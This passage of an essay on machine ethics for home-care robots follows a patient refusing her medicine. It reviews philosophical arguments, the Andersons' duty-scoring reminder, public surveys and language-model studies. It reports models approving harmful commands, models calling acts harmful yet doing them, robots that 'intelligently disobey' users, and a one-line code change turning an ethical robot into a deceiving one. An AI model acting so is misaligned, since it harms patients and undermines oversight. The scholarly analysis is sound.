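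Véliz cites psychopaths as intelligent people who cannot appreciate morality because they lack moral emotions. Semler answers that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly, or that their problem may be poor rational self-control.

When the woman refuses her tablet, a nurse's ability to feel probably helps most with noticing what is wrong. A nurse who has been dizzy on a staircase may guess why the woman is gripping her chair before anyone mentions dizziness. Engineers could give a robot the same fact, but only if they thought of it or it was in their data. Feeling therefore seems to be a very good way to reach moral judgements, but Véliz has not shown that it is the only way. Her claim that a robot cannot care about the woman is harder to refute. Semler thinks the robot could want others to be well off, but agrees that it would not feel anything for them.

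### Acting for the right reasons

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that deploying autonomous weapons would be wrong even if the weapons made moral decisions as well as people do, because the weapons could not act for the right reasons in matters of life and death. Simpson (2024) sets out this argument in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* and considers it unsound.

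Purves and his colleagues compare an autonomous weapon to a sociopathic soldier who is not moved by moral reasons. Many people would be uneasy about an army that recruited such soldiers as a matter of policy, even if the soldiers behaved correctly. Purves and his colleagues think this objection can be outweighed if the weapon makes far fewer mistakes than people. They also accept the odd consequence that a landmine able to tell soldiers from civilians would face an objection that an ordinary landmine does not, because only the first kind chooses whom to kill.

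The soldier example has a parallel in care. One nurse lets a woman skip a tablet because the decision is the woman's, and another lets her skip it because the nurse's shift ends in five minutes. The woman would rightly think less of the second nurse if she knew why. A robot has neither motive. If the objection to the second nurse is that her motive is bad, it doesn't apply to the robot. If lacking a good motive is enough, the objection does apply, but it would also seem to apply to a pill dispenser that stops beeping after two reminders. Purves and his colleagues could answer, as they do about landmines, that the dispenser doesn't make a choice.

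The soldier may also make people uneasy because they expect him to do something terrible once nobody is watching. The example rules this out, but readers may still feel uneasy for that reason. The argument also concerns life and death, so it is much weaker when the refused tablet is a vitamin.

Semler challenges the premise that a machine cannot act for moral reasons. She thinks an unconscious robot would do so if it believed that helping a stranger was right, wanted to do what is right, and therefore helped. Véliz would say that the robot cannot want anything.

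### Judgement that resists rules

Purves and his colleagues also object that morality cannot be codified, that is, reduced to rules that anyone could follow. *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) explains that an autonomous weapon would need programming that replicates human moral judgement, which programmers could not write if such judgement does not consist of rules.

Véliz holds the same view of morality, that it is more a matter of knowing how than of knowing that. Suppose a programmer wants a machine that doesn't make people suffer and tells it never to make them cry. It will then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer can add an exception for vaccines, but the machine is still following a substitute for morality and will go wrong wherever the substitute differs from morality itself. The rule "Accept a competent adult's refusal" has the same problem. It needs an exception for a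 woman who thinks she has already taken her tablet and another for one who has just read that the drug is poison, and the list of exceptions has no obvious end.

Formosa and Ryan reply that people also struggle to write down how to play Go expertly, yet programs have learned to play it that well. They argue that engineers can train a machine on examples of good moral judgement in the same way. Misselhorn (2024), in *Machine Ethics in Care*, adds that rules may be enough to build a system for a single field, though a general solver of moral problems may be impossible.

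Home care is messier than this suggests. The woman may refuse because she is fasting, or because she has quarrelled with the daughter who fills the pillbox. Still, the reply about learning seems right as far as it goes. If the difficulty is that nobody can write the rules, it counts only against building the machine from written rules, as Semler also points out.

Misselhorn warns that engineers can hardly tell when a learning system has acquired a moral capacity or how it will develop, which could put patients at risk. Alaieri and Vellino argue in *Ethical Decision Making in Robots* that an ethical robot must conform to norms, but that people must also be able to get an explanation of its decisions, or they have no grounds for trusting them. Decisions based on rules are easier to explain than those of a trained network. Even AlphaGo's developers struggled to say why it had made a brilliant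 move or a blunder.

An engineer therefore faces a trade-off between written rules, which people can inspect but which don't cover every case, and a trained system, which can handle more cases but gives answers whose basis people can't see. Misselhorn proposes a mixture for care, in which people set a framework of values and the machine learns how to apply it to a particular setting.

### Morality without a mind

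The rival account drops most of these conditions. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argue that a moral agent need not have free will, mental states or responsibility. They call this "mind-less morality". To be an agent, a system needs three properties:

- *Interactivity*: it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- *Autonomy*: it can change its state without a stimulus.
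- *Adaptability*: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

A care robot could have all three. It reacts when the woman speaks, starts its evening round without anyone telling it to, and changes how it reminds her based on what has worked.

Whether a system has these properties depends on what Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction, the set of features an observer chooses to look at. They treat morality as a threshold on those features. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any of them violates it. For the robot, the threshold might be that it gives no more than two reminders and reports every refusal of a heart drug.

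This has a practical advantage, because an inspector can check a threshold without first settling what consciousness is. Floridi and Sanders acknowledge the drawback, a much larger class of moral agents, which Véliz considers too serious to accept. A tornado also moves without human help, and she sees no sense in calling something a moral agent while refusing to evaluate it as a responsible one.

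Grodzinsky and colleagues object to the account on its own terms, by comparing what a user can see with what a designer can see. The woman may watch the robot change its behaviour and think it adaptable, while the designer knows that a fixed table produces every change. Grodzinsky and colleagues deny that a system with a table it cannot modify is a moral agent, whatever it looks like to the user.

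A bigger problem is that the account can show that the robot stays within its limit of two reminders, but not that the limit is a good one. Misselhorn's position is more modest and easier to defend. She counts such machines as moral agents only in a functional sense. They process moral information and use moral criteria to choose between options, but they follow the norms they are given without questioning them. They count as moral only against a background of human practice, just as a chatbot's sentence about apples has meaning only because people talk about apples.

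### Whether "safe" is the better word

In *Can we program or train robots to be good*, the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey (2017) thinks that researchers use "moral" and "ethical" too freely, often for robots that do something closer to keeping people safe. One of her examples is a robot that Winfield and colleagues called "minimally ethical". It kept another robot, which stood in for a person, from falling into a hole by blocking its path. When two robots headed for the hole at once, it sometimes dithered between them.

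Sharkey points out that the programmers set the robot's preferences and that their program also caused its dithering. In later work, Vanderelst and Winfield programmed one robot to warn a stand-in person who was heading for the wrong target, then programmed another version to mislead the stand-in. They concluded that an unethical robot was just as easy to program as an ethical one.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also want machine ethicists to say what makes their machines moral as well as safe. Lifts have sensors that stop the doors closing on people, but people don't call the doors ethical. They add that ethics cannot be reduced to safety. "Safe" is therefore an awkward word for a robot that handles refusals. If safety were all that mattered, the robot might keep pressing the woman until she took her heart drug. Respecting her refusal means accepting some risk to her health for the sake of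 her freedom.

"Safe" is therefore an accurate word for the robot at the hole, but it is misleading for the robot with the tablet because it hides a judgement about how much the woman's wishes should count. "Moral" is also misleading, because it suggests that the robot made that judgement and cares about her. A manufacturer would do better to tell her what the robot does, for example that it stops after two refusals and calls a nurse if the drug is for her heart.

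Sharkey sees two responses to the limits of present robots. Researchers can continue trying to build ethical ones, or people can keep robots out of situations that demand moral competence. She sees benefits in both but considers the second more responsible. For the evening tablet, this would mean limiting the robot to fetching and carrying, or having a person take over at the first sign of reluctance.

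### Whose morality to program

A machine that could apply any moral view would still need a particular one to apply. According to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, the philosopher Ryan Tonkens argues that people will never agree on which ethical theory to program, which makes the project of building moral machines moot.

Formosa and Ryan answer that people agree on many moral questions without agreeing on a moral theory. Killing for fun is wrong under every plausible theory, and there is broad, though not universal, agreement on the main ethical principles of healthcare. This agreement helps less when someone refuses medicine, because carers can accept the same principles and still disagree about when to stop asking the person to take it.

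Human carers do their work without first settling disagreements about moral theory, such as the one between Kantians and utilitarians. If such disagreement ruled out robots that make moral decisions, it would rule out human carers too. It would also rule out robots with fixed rules, since their designers have to take a side on the same questions.

Disagreement matters more for robots in one respect. Ten nurses will handle refusals in slightly different ways, and a patient who dislikes one nurse's approach can argue with her or ask for another nurse. A manufacturer that installs one view in ten thousand robots removes that variety and repeats its mistakes in every home. The patient may also have no way to persuade the robot. Véliz thinks nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, though people can now argue with a robot in ordinary language and sometimes change what it does.

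Poulsen (2019) takes disagreement as a reason for restraint. He supports robots that make moral decisions but, in the absence of absolute moral truths, would restrict them to limited situations that people have chosen in advance. This seems a better conclusion than Tonkens's. It leaves open who should choose the situations and the values, though the patient has an obvious claim to a say in both.

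### Moral judgement in current models

Much of this debate began when a moral machine meant a program with a list of duties. Engineers now also use language models to control robots. These models learn from large amounts of text and can discuss cases that no programmer foresaw. This weakens the objection that morality cannot be codified, because nobody has to write down every exception.

People often find the models' moral advice good. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Dillion, Mondal and colleagues asked Americans to rate advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and from The Ethicist, an advice column in the New York Times. Participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. These ratings measure how good the advice seemed, and fluent writing may have raised them.

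In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested whether models give consistent moral advice. They gave several models 22 dilemmas and compared the answers with those of 285 Americans. In dilemmas that set a moral rule against a better overall outcome, the models favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did. A second study, with 474 people, found that most of the models also tended to answer "no", so rewording the question reversed their advice.

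A robot with that bias could answer "no" both when asked whether to accept the woman's refusal and when asked whether to keep pressing her. One of Semler's conditions for moral agency is that an agent's decisions change when the moral reasons change. These models' decisions changed with the wording while the reasons stayed the same, which suggests that the models were not reliably responding to reasons.

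Tests designed for robots have also given mixed results. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, built a test partly from hospitals' injury reports and gave models written principles to follow. With the best set of principles, the models agreed with human judgements 84.3 per cent of the time. Software had generated that set from real-world data, and it did better than principles written by people. This suggests that written principles can improve a model's judgement, but disagreeing with people in roughly one case in six is too often for a robot that visits every evening.

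In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Hundt, Azeem and colleagues (2025) reported worse failures. Every model they tested approved at least one command that could cause serious harm, and the models overwhelmingly accepted an instruction to take away a person's mobility aid, such as a wheelchair or cane. All these studies used older models, so the error rates are probably out of date, but newer models still need to be tested for consistency.

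### From a good answer to a good act

A written dilemma also leaves out most of what a robot has to do. Alaieri and Vellino divide a robot's decision into five stages: obtaining information, analysing it, generating possible actions, selecting one, and carrying it out. A researcher who types "an older woman refuses her heart tablet because it makes her dizzy; should the robot insist?" has already done the first two stages and much of the third for the robot. In the woman's home, the robot has to hear a mumbled "not tonight", work out that it is a refusal, and think to ask whether the tablet makes her dizzy.

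The last stage, acting on the moral conclusion, can also fail. A language model may label an act harmful when asked about it, and still do it while working towards a goal. Misselhorn, by contrast, expects a machine that derives its actions from moral principles to act on its conclusion immediately, since it has no weakness of will and no self-interest to tempt it.

A model's answer to a moral question and its behaviour during a task are separate outputs, and training can improve one without improving the other. A care company that wants to know how its robot will treat a refusal therefore has to watch it handle refusals, rather than only ask it what a good carer would do.

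### A robot that always agreed with a good nurse

Suppose a robot passed every such test, and always decided and acted as a good nurse would when someone refused medicine. The objection from codification would then fail, because the robot would have reached the right result, whatever method its makers had used. Véliz's prediction that a machine without feelings cannot respond adequately to ethical problems would also fail. Disagreement would count against the robot only as much as it counts against the nurse, although copying one nurse's outlook into thousands of homes would remain a worry.

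Himma's point about praise and blame would still hold, as would Véliz's claim that the robot does not care. So would the argument from right reasons, which Purves and his colleagues designed for a machine that decides as well as a person. The woman might reasonably mind that nobody had considered her wishes, even though the robot had done what a considerate person would do. But she might mind less at three in the morning, if the alternative was to wait until eight for the nurse. These arguments give her a reason to prefer a person, but Purves and his colleagues allow that good enough results could outweigh their argument.

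In practice, nobody could know that the robot would always match the nurse. A company could at most show that the two had agreed on, say, a thousand past refusals. If the robot had been responding to the woman's tone of voice and the nurse to her reasons for refusing, they might still disagree the first time she refused politely because of chest pain. The robot's reasons therefore matter even to someone who cares only about results. Testers could check what the robot responds to by applying the tracking condition, keeping her tone the same while varying whether she is dizzy, confused or just tired of tablets.

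## The case for robots that make moral decisions

A care company could avoid most of this testing by having its robot pass every refusal to a nurse. Machine ethicists still have several reasons for building robots that decide for themselves. The reason that best fits care concerns people who want to keep living in their own homes.

### Living at home without a supervisor

Misselhorn's argument has four steps:

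1. Care robots could let frail people stay at home for longer, which many of them want.
2. The robots can do this only if no human carer has to supervise them permanently.
3. A robot without permanent supervision will face morally charged situations by itself.
4. So it needs some ability to make moral decisions.

The argument is based on the freedom of the person in care, not on the cost of care. Misselhorn is wary of the common claim that a shortage of carers makes robots necessary, and points out that rich countries could also let more care workers immigrate. The robot she describes would give medicines, food and drink, help someone out of bed, and react if they fell or stopped moving. A carer who had to watch the robot do all this might as well do it herself.

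The argument is weaker against a design with a nurse on call, because such a robot is neither permanently supervised nor left to itself. It can work alone all day and call the nurse when the woman refuses her tablet. Misselhorn considers remotely operated robots and objects that they could not remind someone to take a medicine she is about to forget. That objection applies to a robot that somebody has to steer, but not to one that gives the reminder by itself and leaves only the decision about a refusal to the nurse.

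The case for letting robots make moral decisions is harder to resist when the decisions are small. When someone has been sitting still for an hour, a robot has to decide whether to disturb them, and choices like this come up many times a day. No care service could have a nurse make all of them. *Building a Companion* (Berlinger, 2026) describes ElliQ, a home companion robot that keeps track of its user's medicines by itself and can notify a carer if the user is not feeling well. Somebody has to decide how unwell the user must be before ElliQ notifies a carer, and the robot then has to apply that standard to whatever the user tells it.

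### A moral avatar

A robot that makes such choices needs values to guide them. Christopher Cloos's Utilibot, an early proposal that Misselhorn discusses, would do whatever was best for its user's health and wellbeing. It would constantly monitor the user's pulse, blood pressure and other vital signs, and could recognise a stroke early, so it might help the woman who refuses a vitamin pill because she is having a stroke. But Misselhorn objects that Cloos never asks how this constant monitoring fits with the user's privacy.

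Misselhorn would have the robot apply its user's values. She calls such a robot a *moral avatar*, an extension of the user's moral character. The robot starts from a fixed list of values based on Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen's capability approach, a theory of what people need to flourish and are morally entitled to. The list includes life, bodily health and the chance to form one's own idea of a good life. The user decides how much each value counts.

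Misselhorn (2019), in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, describes how to build one:

1. Researchers interview older people to find out which values matter to them in care.
2. They write scenarios in which these values conflict. In one, the robot could send health data to a hospital, which protects the user's health at the expense of her privacy.
3. Programmers translate the scenarios into a form that the robot can process.
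4. Each new user chooses between options in the scenarios, and the robot infers how she ranks the values.

The robot keeps adjusting this profile as the user comments on its decisions, and the user can override any decision. If the woman with the evening tablet ranks her freedom well above her health, her robot might remind her once and tell nobody. A more anxious neighbour's robot might remind him three times and then ring his daughter. Misselhorn thinks such a robot could protect people's autonomy better than relatives or carers, who may be tempted to impose their own views.

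She limits the proposal to people who are physically frail but can still make fundamental decisions about their lives. This excludes many people who need reminders. Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* reports that nearly 22 per cent of Americans aged 65 and over have mild cognitive impairment, and predicts that robots that help them with medicines and safety checks will need ethical guidance too. An avatar could keep applying the values someone chose before their memory failed, but they might no longer hold those values and would struggle to correct the avatar.

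The override has a similar weakness. Misselhorn argues that people would not be giving up their moral autonomy, because the avatar decides only when they cannot and they can always correct it. But someone who is asleep, confused or unconscious cannot correct it. These are also the times when an avatar would be most useful, since the robot could ask the woman herself when she is awake and clear-headed.

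A profile also records how she weighs her values, not why she is refusing tonight. Knowing that she ranked freedom first in the spring helps the robot respect a considered refusal, but it does not show whether this one is considered. She may have ranked her health low because she feels she is a burden and does not deserve care. Misselhorn recognizes that hardship can distort preferences in this way, and suggests discussing the values with older people in groups instead of just recording their answers. Those discussions would help researchers draw up the list of values, but they would not help a woman who later fills in the scenarios alone.

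### Whether moral machines are inevitable

Machine ethicists also give reasons that apply outside care. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins examine six of these besides public trust and reject them all. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects separate replies from eight machine ethicists and commentators, who often disagree with one another. Formosa and Ryan also answer the critique point by point.

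One argument for building robots that make moral decisions is that artificial moral agents are inevitable. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins disagree, because a robot in a morally charged situation need not have a moral role. The roboticist Alan Winfield agrees with them that explicit ethical agents are not inevitable, and doubts that using them in the real world would be wise. Around the same time, Winfield, Michael and colleagues wrote in *Machine Ethics* that they knew of only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots, all in constrained laboratory settings.

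The philosopher Fabio Fossa gives a better defence in a paper by Poulsen and colleagues. He argues that if a task takes moral judgement when a person does it, automating the whole task hands that judgement to the machine. Corti, a system that listens to emergency calls, automates only part of the call-handler's job, so it is not a counterexample. Designers could make a robot stop whenever it meets a moral question, but few people would want to buy such a robot. Fossa's argument still leaves people free to automate only part of a task, though he doubts that they will do so on purely moral grounds.

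The philosopher Alejandro Rosas expects the need to come later. He thinks a care robot with a limited job can follow rules whose moral basis only its programmers know. In his view, it will need its own moral reasoning once it can learn about any subject and move about freely, because it will then understand how people can be harmed and should also know that harm is bad. Language models can now discuss almost any subject, so the first half of his condition is much closer to being met than when he wrote. But Formosa and Ryan acknowledge that moral machines would not be desirable just because they were inevitable.

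### Harm and unpredictable surroundings

A more practical reason to build such robots is to prevent harm. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that people already know how to make dangerous machines safe, for example by putting guards over lawnmower blades and keeping chainsaws out of nurseries.

Formosa and Ryan describe three kinds of cases in which a safe robot is not enough. In the first, doing nothing allows harm, as when someone falls into a river and a robot that only avoids pushing people in does not help. In the second, two people's safety conflicts, as when a robotic triage nurse has too little medicine for everyone. In the third, safety conflicts with another value, as when a patient refuses medicine.

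In Fossa's starker example, a patient whose illness has not affected her judgement decides to stop eating, and her robot goes on feeding her without physically hurting her. The robot wrongs her even though it is safe. In Scientific American, the Andersons imagine an everyday case in which two residents of a home want the television remote at the same time. Nobody's safety is at stake, but the robot has to be fair, so it gives the remote to the resident who did not get to choose the programme the day before.

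These examples meet van Wynsberghe and Robbins's demand to know what ethics adds to safety, but they do not yet show that the robot should make the judgement. Formosa and Ryan add that a robot needs moral reasoning in such cases only if passing the decision to a person is impossible, too slow, too inefficient or otherwise inappropriate. A self-driving car about to crash clearly meets this condition. When someone refuses a tablet, there is usually time to ring a nurse, so whether the robot needs moral reasoning depends on what counts as "too inefficient". A care company could use those words to justify removing the nurse whenever she costs more than the software.

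Poulsen, who studies care robots, would combine both approaches by letting built-in safety always override the robot's moral decisions. His example is a self-driving wheelchair that lets an impatient user take the controls because he values his independence, but takes them back if the user is about to hit someone. Poulsen also thinks care should fit each person's values, and reports a study with 102 participants that found a robot designed to do this acceptable and usable. His arrangement works well for preventing collisions, which sensors can detect. It works less well when the woman refuses her heart tablet, because she would have no right to refuse if safety always came first.

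Some machine ethicists argue that a robot too complex for engineers to fully predict its behaviour needs moral competence to govern itself. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would instead restrict where the robot works. Robbins calls this "envelopment" in later work that Formosa and Ryan discuss. A dishwasher is enveloped because it washes dishes inside a closed box, so it cannot hit anyone with a plate as a humanoid robot at the sink might.

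Formosa and Ryan object that nobody can put barricades around a care robot. Designers can't close off its surroundings, but they can still restrict which medicines it handles. Winfield rejects the argument from complexity for another reason. He argues that all robots are somewhat unpredictable because the real world is, so he sees no special case for moral machines.

### Refusing to be misused

A robot with moral judgement might also refuse to help someone do wrong. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that it is often unclear what counts as misuse. For example, a breathalyser that stops a car from starting could prevent a woman who has been drinking from escaping a violent partner. If an older person asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine, bringing it might be bad for his health or simply good service.

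Formosa and Ryan think the breathalyser example supports the case for moral machines, because an ordinary breathalyser cannot take the violence into account. Poulsen disagrees and would never give a breathalyser moral discretion, because its whole purpose is safety and any choice it made in such a dilemma could hurt someone.

The replies about the wine are more useful for care. Formosa and Ryan think a relative would usually bring it, because people do not normally force healthy choices on others. The philosopher Erica Neely, another of the eight, thinks preventing misuse is a poor reason for building moral machines, since almost any object can be misused. She thinks the answer depends on what the robot is for. A robot that only fetches things is like a grabbing tool and should bring the wine. A care robot may refuse if its owner accepted it as a guardian of his health, but in palliative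 care his pleasure may matter more than his health. The Andersons would have the robot contact his doctor if the doctor had asked to be told about heavy drinking.

Neely's answer gives the person's consent the right importance, but it would require a robot to know a great deal. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023) describes a man in a care home who asks a robot for a bag that may contain cigarettes. It proposes that the robot work out the consequences and "intelligently disobey" if they are bad. The robot would then explain its refusal, so that the man could argue back, and suggest an alternative if it can. But a competent adult may choose to smoke, so refusing to bring him his own bag prevents misuse only if his smoking would break the home's rules or put someone else's health at risk.

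### Better judgement than people's

Some machine ethicists hope that robots will reason better than people. The computer scientist James Gips suggested that a robot could live as a moral saint, which few people manage. It would be impartial, consistent and tireless. The Andersons add that evolution has led people to favour themselves and their own group, and that engineers can leave this bias out of robots.

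Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that nobody can call a machine's moral judgement better than a person's without a standard of moral truth, and that philosophers dispute whether such a standard exists and whether people could know it. They add that good judgement may require emotions, and that people who hand their moral decisions to machines may lose moral skill.

Formosa and Ryan reply that comparing two decisions does not require a complete theory of moral truth. A driver with a split second to react acts on instinct, whereas a car's computer may have time to weigh the moral considerations. They take the loss of skill seriously, but think it would be perverse to reject a better decision-maker so that people could keep making worse choices. People could still practise on other decisions. Winfield, however, writes that the machines built so far are in no sense better at moral reasoning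 than people, and his own experiments convinced him that robots do not resolve dilemmas better either.

When a woman refuses her evening tablet, a robot's most plausible advantage over a nurse is that it doesn't need to hurry. A nurse with five more visits to make may accept the refusal too quickly or press too hard. The robot's ability to decide quickly helps little, since nobody has to settle the matter in a split second. Extra time improves the robot's judgement only if it uses that time to find out why she refused.

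The last reason is that people would learn about morality by trying to program it. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt this because human moral reasoning owes more to emotion, circumstance and evolution than to ethical theories. Formosa and Ryan point out that the Andersons' program derived a principle of medical ethics that the Andersons say nobody had stated before. That is some evidence that machine ethics can teach people something. But researchers can learn it in a laboratory, so this is not a reason to put such a robot in a patient's home.

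### A proposed moratorium

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reject all these reasons and propose a moratorium on commercialising "robots claiming to have ethical reasoning skills". The moratorium would protect the public from the technology while academics continued to study the issues. Machine ethicists would have to find better reasons for building such robots before anyone could sell them.

Winfield called a ban on robots that make moral decisions premature, because nobody had begun to develop one commercially. If that changed, he would want a public consultation first and then stricter regulation than for other robots. Formosa and Ryan reject a general ban and would judge each use separately.

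A manufacturer could easily avoid the proposed moratorium by removing the word "ethical" from its advertising and selling the same robot, which would still decide when to override a patient's refusal. The moratorium would stop misleading claims, which also concern van Wynsberghe and Robbins, but to protect patients it would have to restrict what robots do. For example, a regulator might forbid robots from deciding without a person what to do when a patient refuses prescribed medicine, however the robots are marketed.

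### How the Andersons' reminder decides

Misselhorn describes the Andersons' medication reminder as the most detailed and promising attempt to give moral capacities to a care system for older people. An early version was called EthEl, and the Andersons later used the same procedure in Nao. The program uses the overseer's estimates to score each possible action on the three duties of respecting autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good. A score of +2 means the action strongly fulfils the duty, 0 means it does not affect the duty, and −2 means it strongly violates the duty.

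Misselhorn illustrates the scoring with a patient who refuses an antibiotic for religious reasons and understands the consequences, which are not too serious. Accepting the refusal scores +2 for autonomy, −1 for harm and −1 for benefit. Trying again to persuade the patient scores −1, +1 and +1.

The same method can be applied to the evening tablet. The autonomy scores for leaving the woman alone (+2) and reminding her again (−1) come from Misselhorn's case. The score for alerting the overseer (−2) comes from a later version of the robot that Anderson and Anderson (2017) presented. The other numbers are illustrative, as is the choice to add the three scores with equal weight.

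Suppose the tablet is for her heart and is due at eight. The physician enters a maximum harm of 2 and a maximum loss of benefit of 1, both reached after three hours. If both grow steadily, the harm after *t* hours is 2*t*/3 and the lost benefit is *t*/3, which add up to *t*. Leaving her alone violates the two duties by *t*, while a reminder or an alert fulfils them by *t* if it works. The totals are 2 − *t* for leaving her alone, *t* − 1 for a reminder and *t* − 2 for an alert.

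| Time | Leave her alone | Remind her again | Alert the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 pm | +2 | −1 | −2 |
| 9 pm | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| 10 pm | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 11 pm | −1 | +2 | +1 |

The robot leaves her alone until half past nine, when a reminder becomes the better choice. If she refuses again, another reminder is unlikely to work, so the robot compares only leaving her alone with alerting the overseer, and it alerts the overseer just after ten. For a vitamin pill with no harm and a maximum loss of benefit of 1, leaving her alone always scores at least +1 and a reminder at most 0, so the robot does not bother her again that evening.

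The times depend on the weights, and the Andersons do not choose these by hand. From only four of the 18 possible patterns of scores, already judged by ethicists, their learning program derived a principle that gave the right answer for the other 14. In a later version that Misselhorn describes, the principle prefers one action to another if at least one of these conditions holds:

- It scores at least 1 point better on harm.
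- It scores at least 3 points better on benefit.
- It scores no more than 1 point worse on harm, 3 on benefit and 1 on autonomy.

With the illustrative scores for the heart tablet, an alert scores 4*t*/3 points better on harm than leaving her alone. The difference passes 1 point after 45 minutes, so the robot would alert the overseer just after 8:45, over an hour earlier than with equal weights. For the vitamin pill, an alert never scores more than 2 points higher on benefit, so the robot would still leave her alone.

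The first two conditions don't take autonomy into account. Once enough harm is at stake, the robot alerts the overseer even if a competent woman has thought her refusal through. The alert doesn't force her to do anything, and the overseer may still respect her decision, but she may have wanted nobody to know about it.

Misselhorn finds three faults in the Andersons' approach. It relies on experts in ethics, though it is unclear what makes someone an expert on how another person should live. Its three duties are too coarse, because they do not distinguish physical health from mental wellbeing or list privacy and dignity separately. The finished rule is also the same for every patient. Her moral avatar is meant to correct all three faults. The Andersons' 2017 version has seven duties, but some of the added ones concern the robot's own work, such as staying ready for use.

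The experts also disagree most about cases like this one. Winfield and colleagues describe how the Andersons tested their later system, GenEth, by asking five ethicists whether they agreed with its decisions. Agreement ranged from 75 to 100 per cent across kinds of decision, and the most contested was whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try to change the patient's mind. The Andersons write in Poulsen and colleagues that machines should not act autonomously where there is no consensus on what is right. By that standard, their robot should handle the easy refusals and leave the disputed ones to a person.

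Even with a good principle, a robot needs to know what has happened. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) simulates the Andersons' dilemma. The resident postpones a reminder once and then acknowledges it, but the robot detects that she has not taken the medicine. She may have forgotten, or she may have acknowledged the reminder to make it stop. The robot could suggest the medicine again and leave her free to choose. That would help if she forgot, but would only annoy her if she was refusing politely.

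### Choosing the rules by asking people

Designers can ask the public rather than ethicists which rules a robot should follow. In one online survey, 223 people in the United States read about Annie, who refuses to take her prescribed medicine. The researchers varied what would happen to her, using eight non-fatal conditions from trivial to severe. For each one, participants chose which of 12 actions the robot might take. Six affected her privacy, such as telling her doctor, and six affected her autonomy, such as asking again or physically restraining her.

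Participants agreed that the robot could always ask again and should never restrain her. For the three most severe conditions, they accepted that it should record her refusal and tell her doctor or someone she trusted. For the milder conditions, they reached no consensus on even small intrusions into her privacy. More than 75 per cent of participants agreed on about half of the combinations of action and illness.

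The researchers considered this promising and drew five rules from it. The results would also support having the robot apply the rules that nearly everyone accepts while a person handles the rest. However, half of the participants were 34 or younger, so few were likely to be living with a care robot soon. A majority can also agree on a rule that is wrong for a particular patient, which is why Misselhorn thinks adding public opinion to expert opinion would still be paternalistic.

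In *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022) surveyed 100 members of the public and 22 ethics experts about deception. The experts answered according to five formal theories, including utilitarianism and the ethics of care. Participants judged whether it was acceptable to deceive an older adult to keep her at the task of learning to sort pills when her mistakes frustrated her. They also judged whether it was acceptable to let a child win at the board game Connect Four when the child was frustrated by losing.

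The public was significantly less willing to allow deception over the pills than over the game when the adult had sorted half the pills wrongly and the child had lost five games in a row. The experts were too, under every theory except social justice theory. When each had made only one mistake, the difference was significant only under the ethics of care. The expert results are tentative because the group was small and Chen and colleagues left out its frequent "uncertain" answers. But designers benefit from knowing that people with different moral theories can reach the same verdict when a mistake could be dangerous.

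Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) argue that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat them than on how they should treat one another. The surveys support this only in part. Nearly everyone rejects a robot that restrains Annie, but people disagree about whether it should be allowed to tell her doctor about a minor illness, much as they might disagree about a nurse who did so.

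Researchers have continued to write rules for robots. Sermanet and colleagues (2025) tested robot constitutions made up of general principles for a language model. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) sets out nine specific rules for an assistive robot that works with patients. Its developers started from ethical principles and asked what concerns each of the robot's abilities raised in its setting. They then labelled each rule as social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural.

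The rules contain exceptions that begin with "unless". For example, if a patient has physical problems during an exercise session, the robot pauses, tells the patient and alerts a nurse, who checks whether the session can continue. The robot makes the urgent decision to stop, which is easy to reverse, and the nurse makes the harder one. A rule for the evening tablet could work the same way, provided the robot recognised the refusal.

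### Turning an ethical robot into an unethical one

No matter who chooses a robot's moral rules, someone else may change them. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, showed how easily this can be done, using the experiment with a robot that warned or misled a stand-in for a person. They imagined a woman playing a shell game, guessing which cup hides a ball. Her robot, Walter, can see through the cups.

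In the laboratory, two Nao robots played the woman and Walter, and two marked positions on the floor replaced the cups. About once a second, Walter predicted where the woman was heading and compared five options: doing nothing, going to either position, or pointing to either one. Walter separately scored how good each predicted outcome was for her and for itself.

The ethical Walter chose the option with the highest score for the woman, so it pointed out the correct position when she was heading for the wrong one. Vanderelst and Winfield then changed the single line of code that determined which score Walter used. When Walter used its own score, it went to the correct position itself and ignored her. When it used the negative of her score, it pointed her to the wrong position whenever she was heading for the correct one. The rest of the program stayed the same because a robot needs the same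 knowledge of a person's goals to harm her as to help her.

A care company could do damage without reversing a score. In the heart tablet example, if the company gave autonomy a weight of zero, then within minutes of eight o'clock a reminder and an alert would both score higher than leaving the woman alone. A company that wanted to report that its clients took more of their tablets would have a motive to make that change, and the woman would notice only that the robot seemed more insistent.

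Winfield adds in Poulsen and colleagues that hackers could make such changes too. Any robot can be hacked, but he thinks moral machines are unusually vulnerable because a few lines of code hold their ethical rules. Handing refusals to a nurse removes some of this danger, since the robot then has no weights to alter for that decision, but someone could still change which refusals the robot reports.

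Vanderelst and Winfield still support building ethical robots. They considered having each robot check its rules against a secure server and shut down if the check failed, but doubted that this would stop a determined designer or hacker. They concluded that engineering alone cannot prevent misuse and that governments need to pass laws to regulate it. For a care robot, such a law would have to cover changes that the manufacturer makes after the sale, because any weights the manufacturer had put on the secure server would pass the check.

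## Which person should decide

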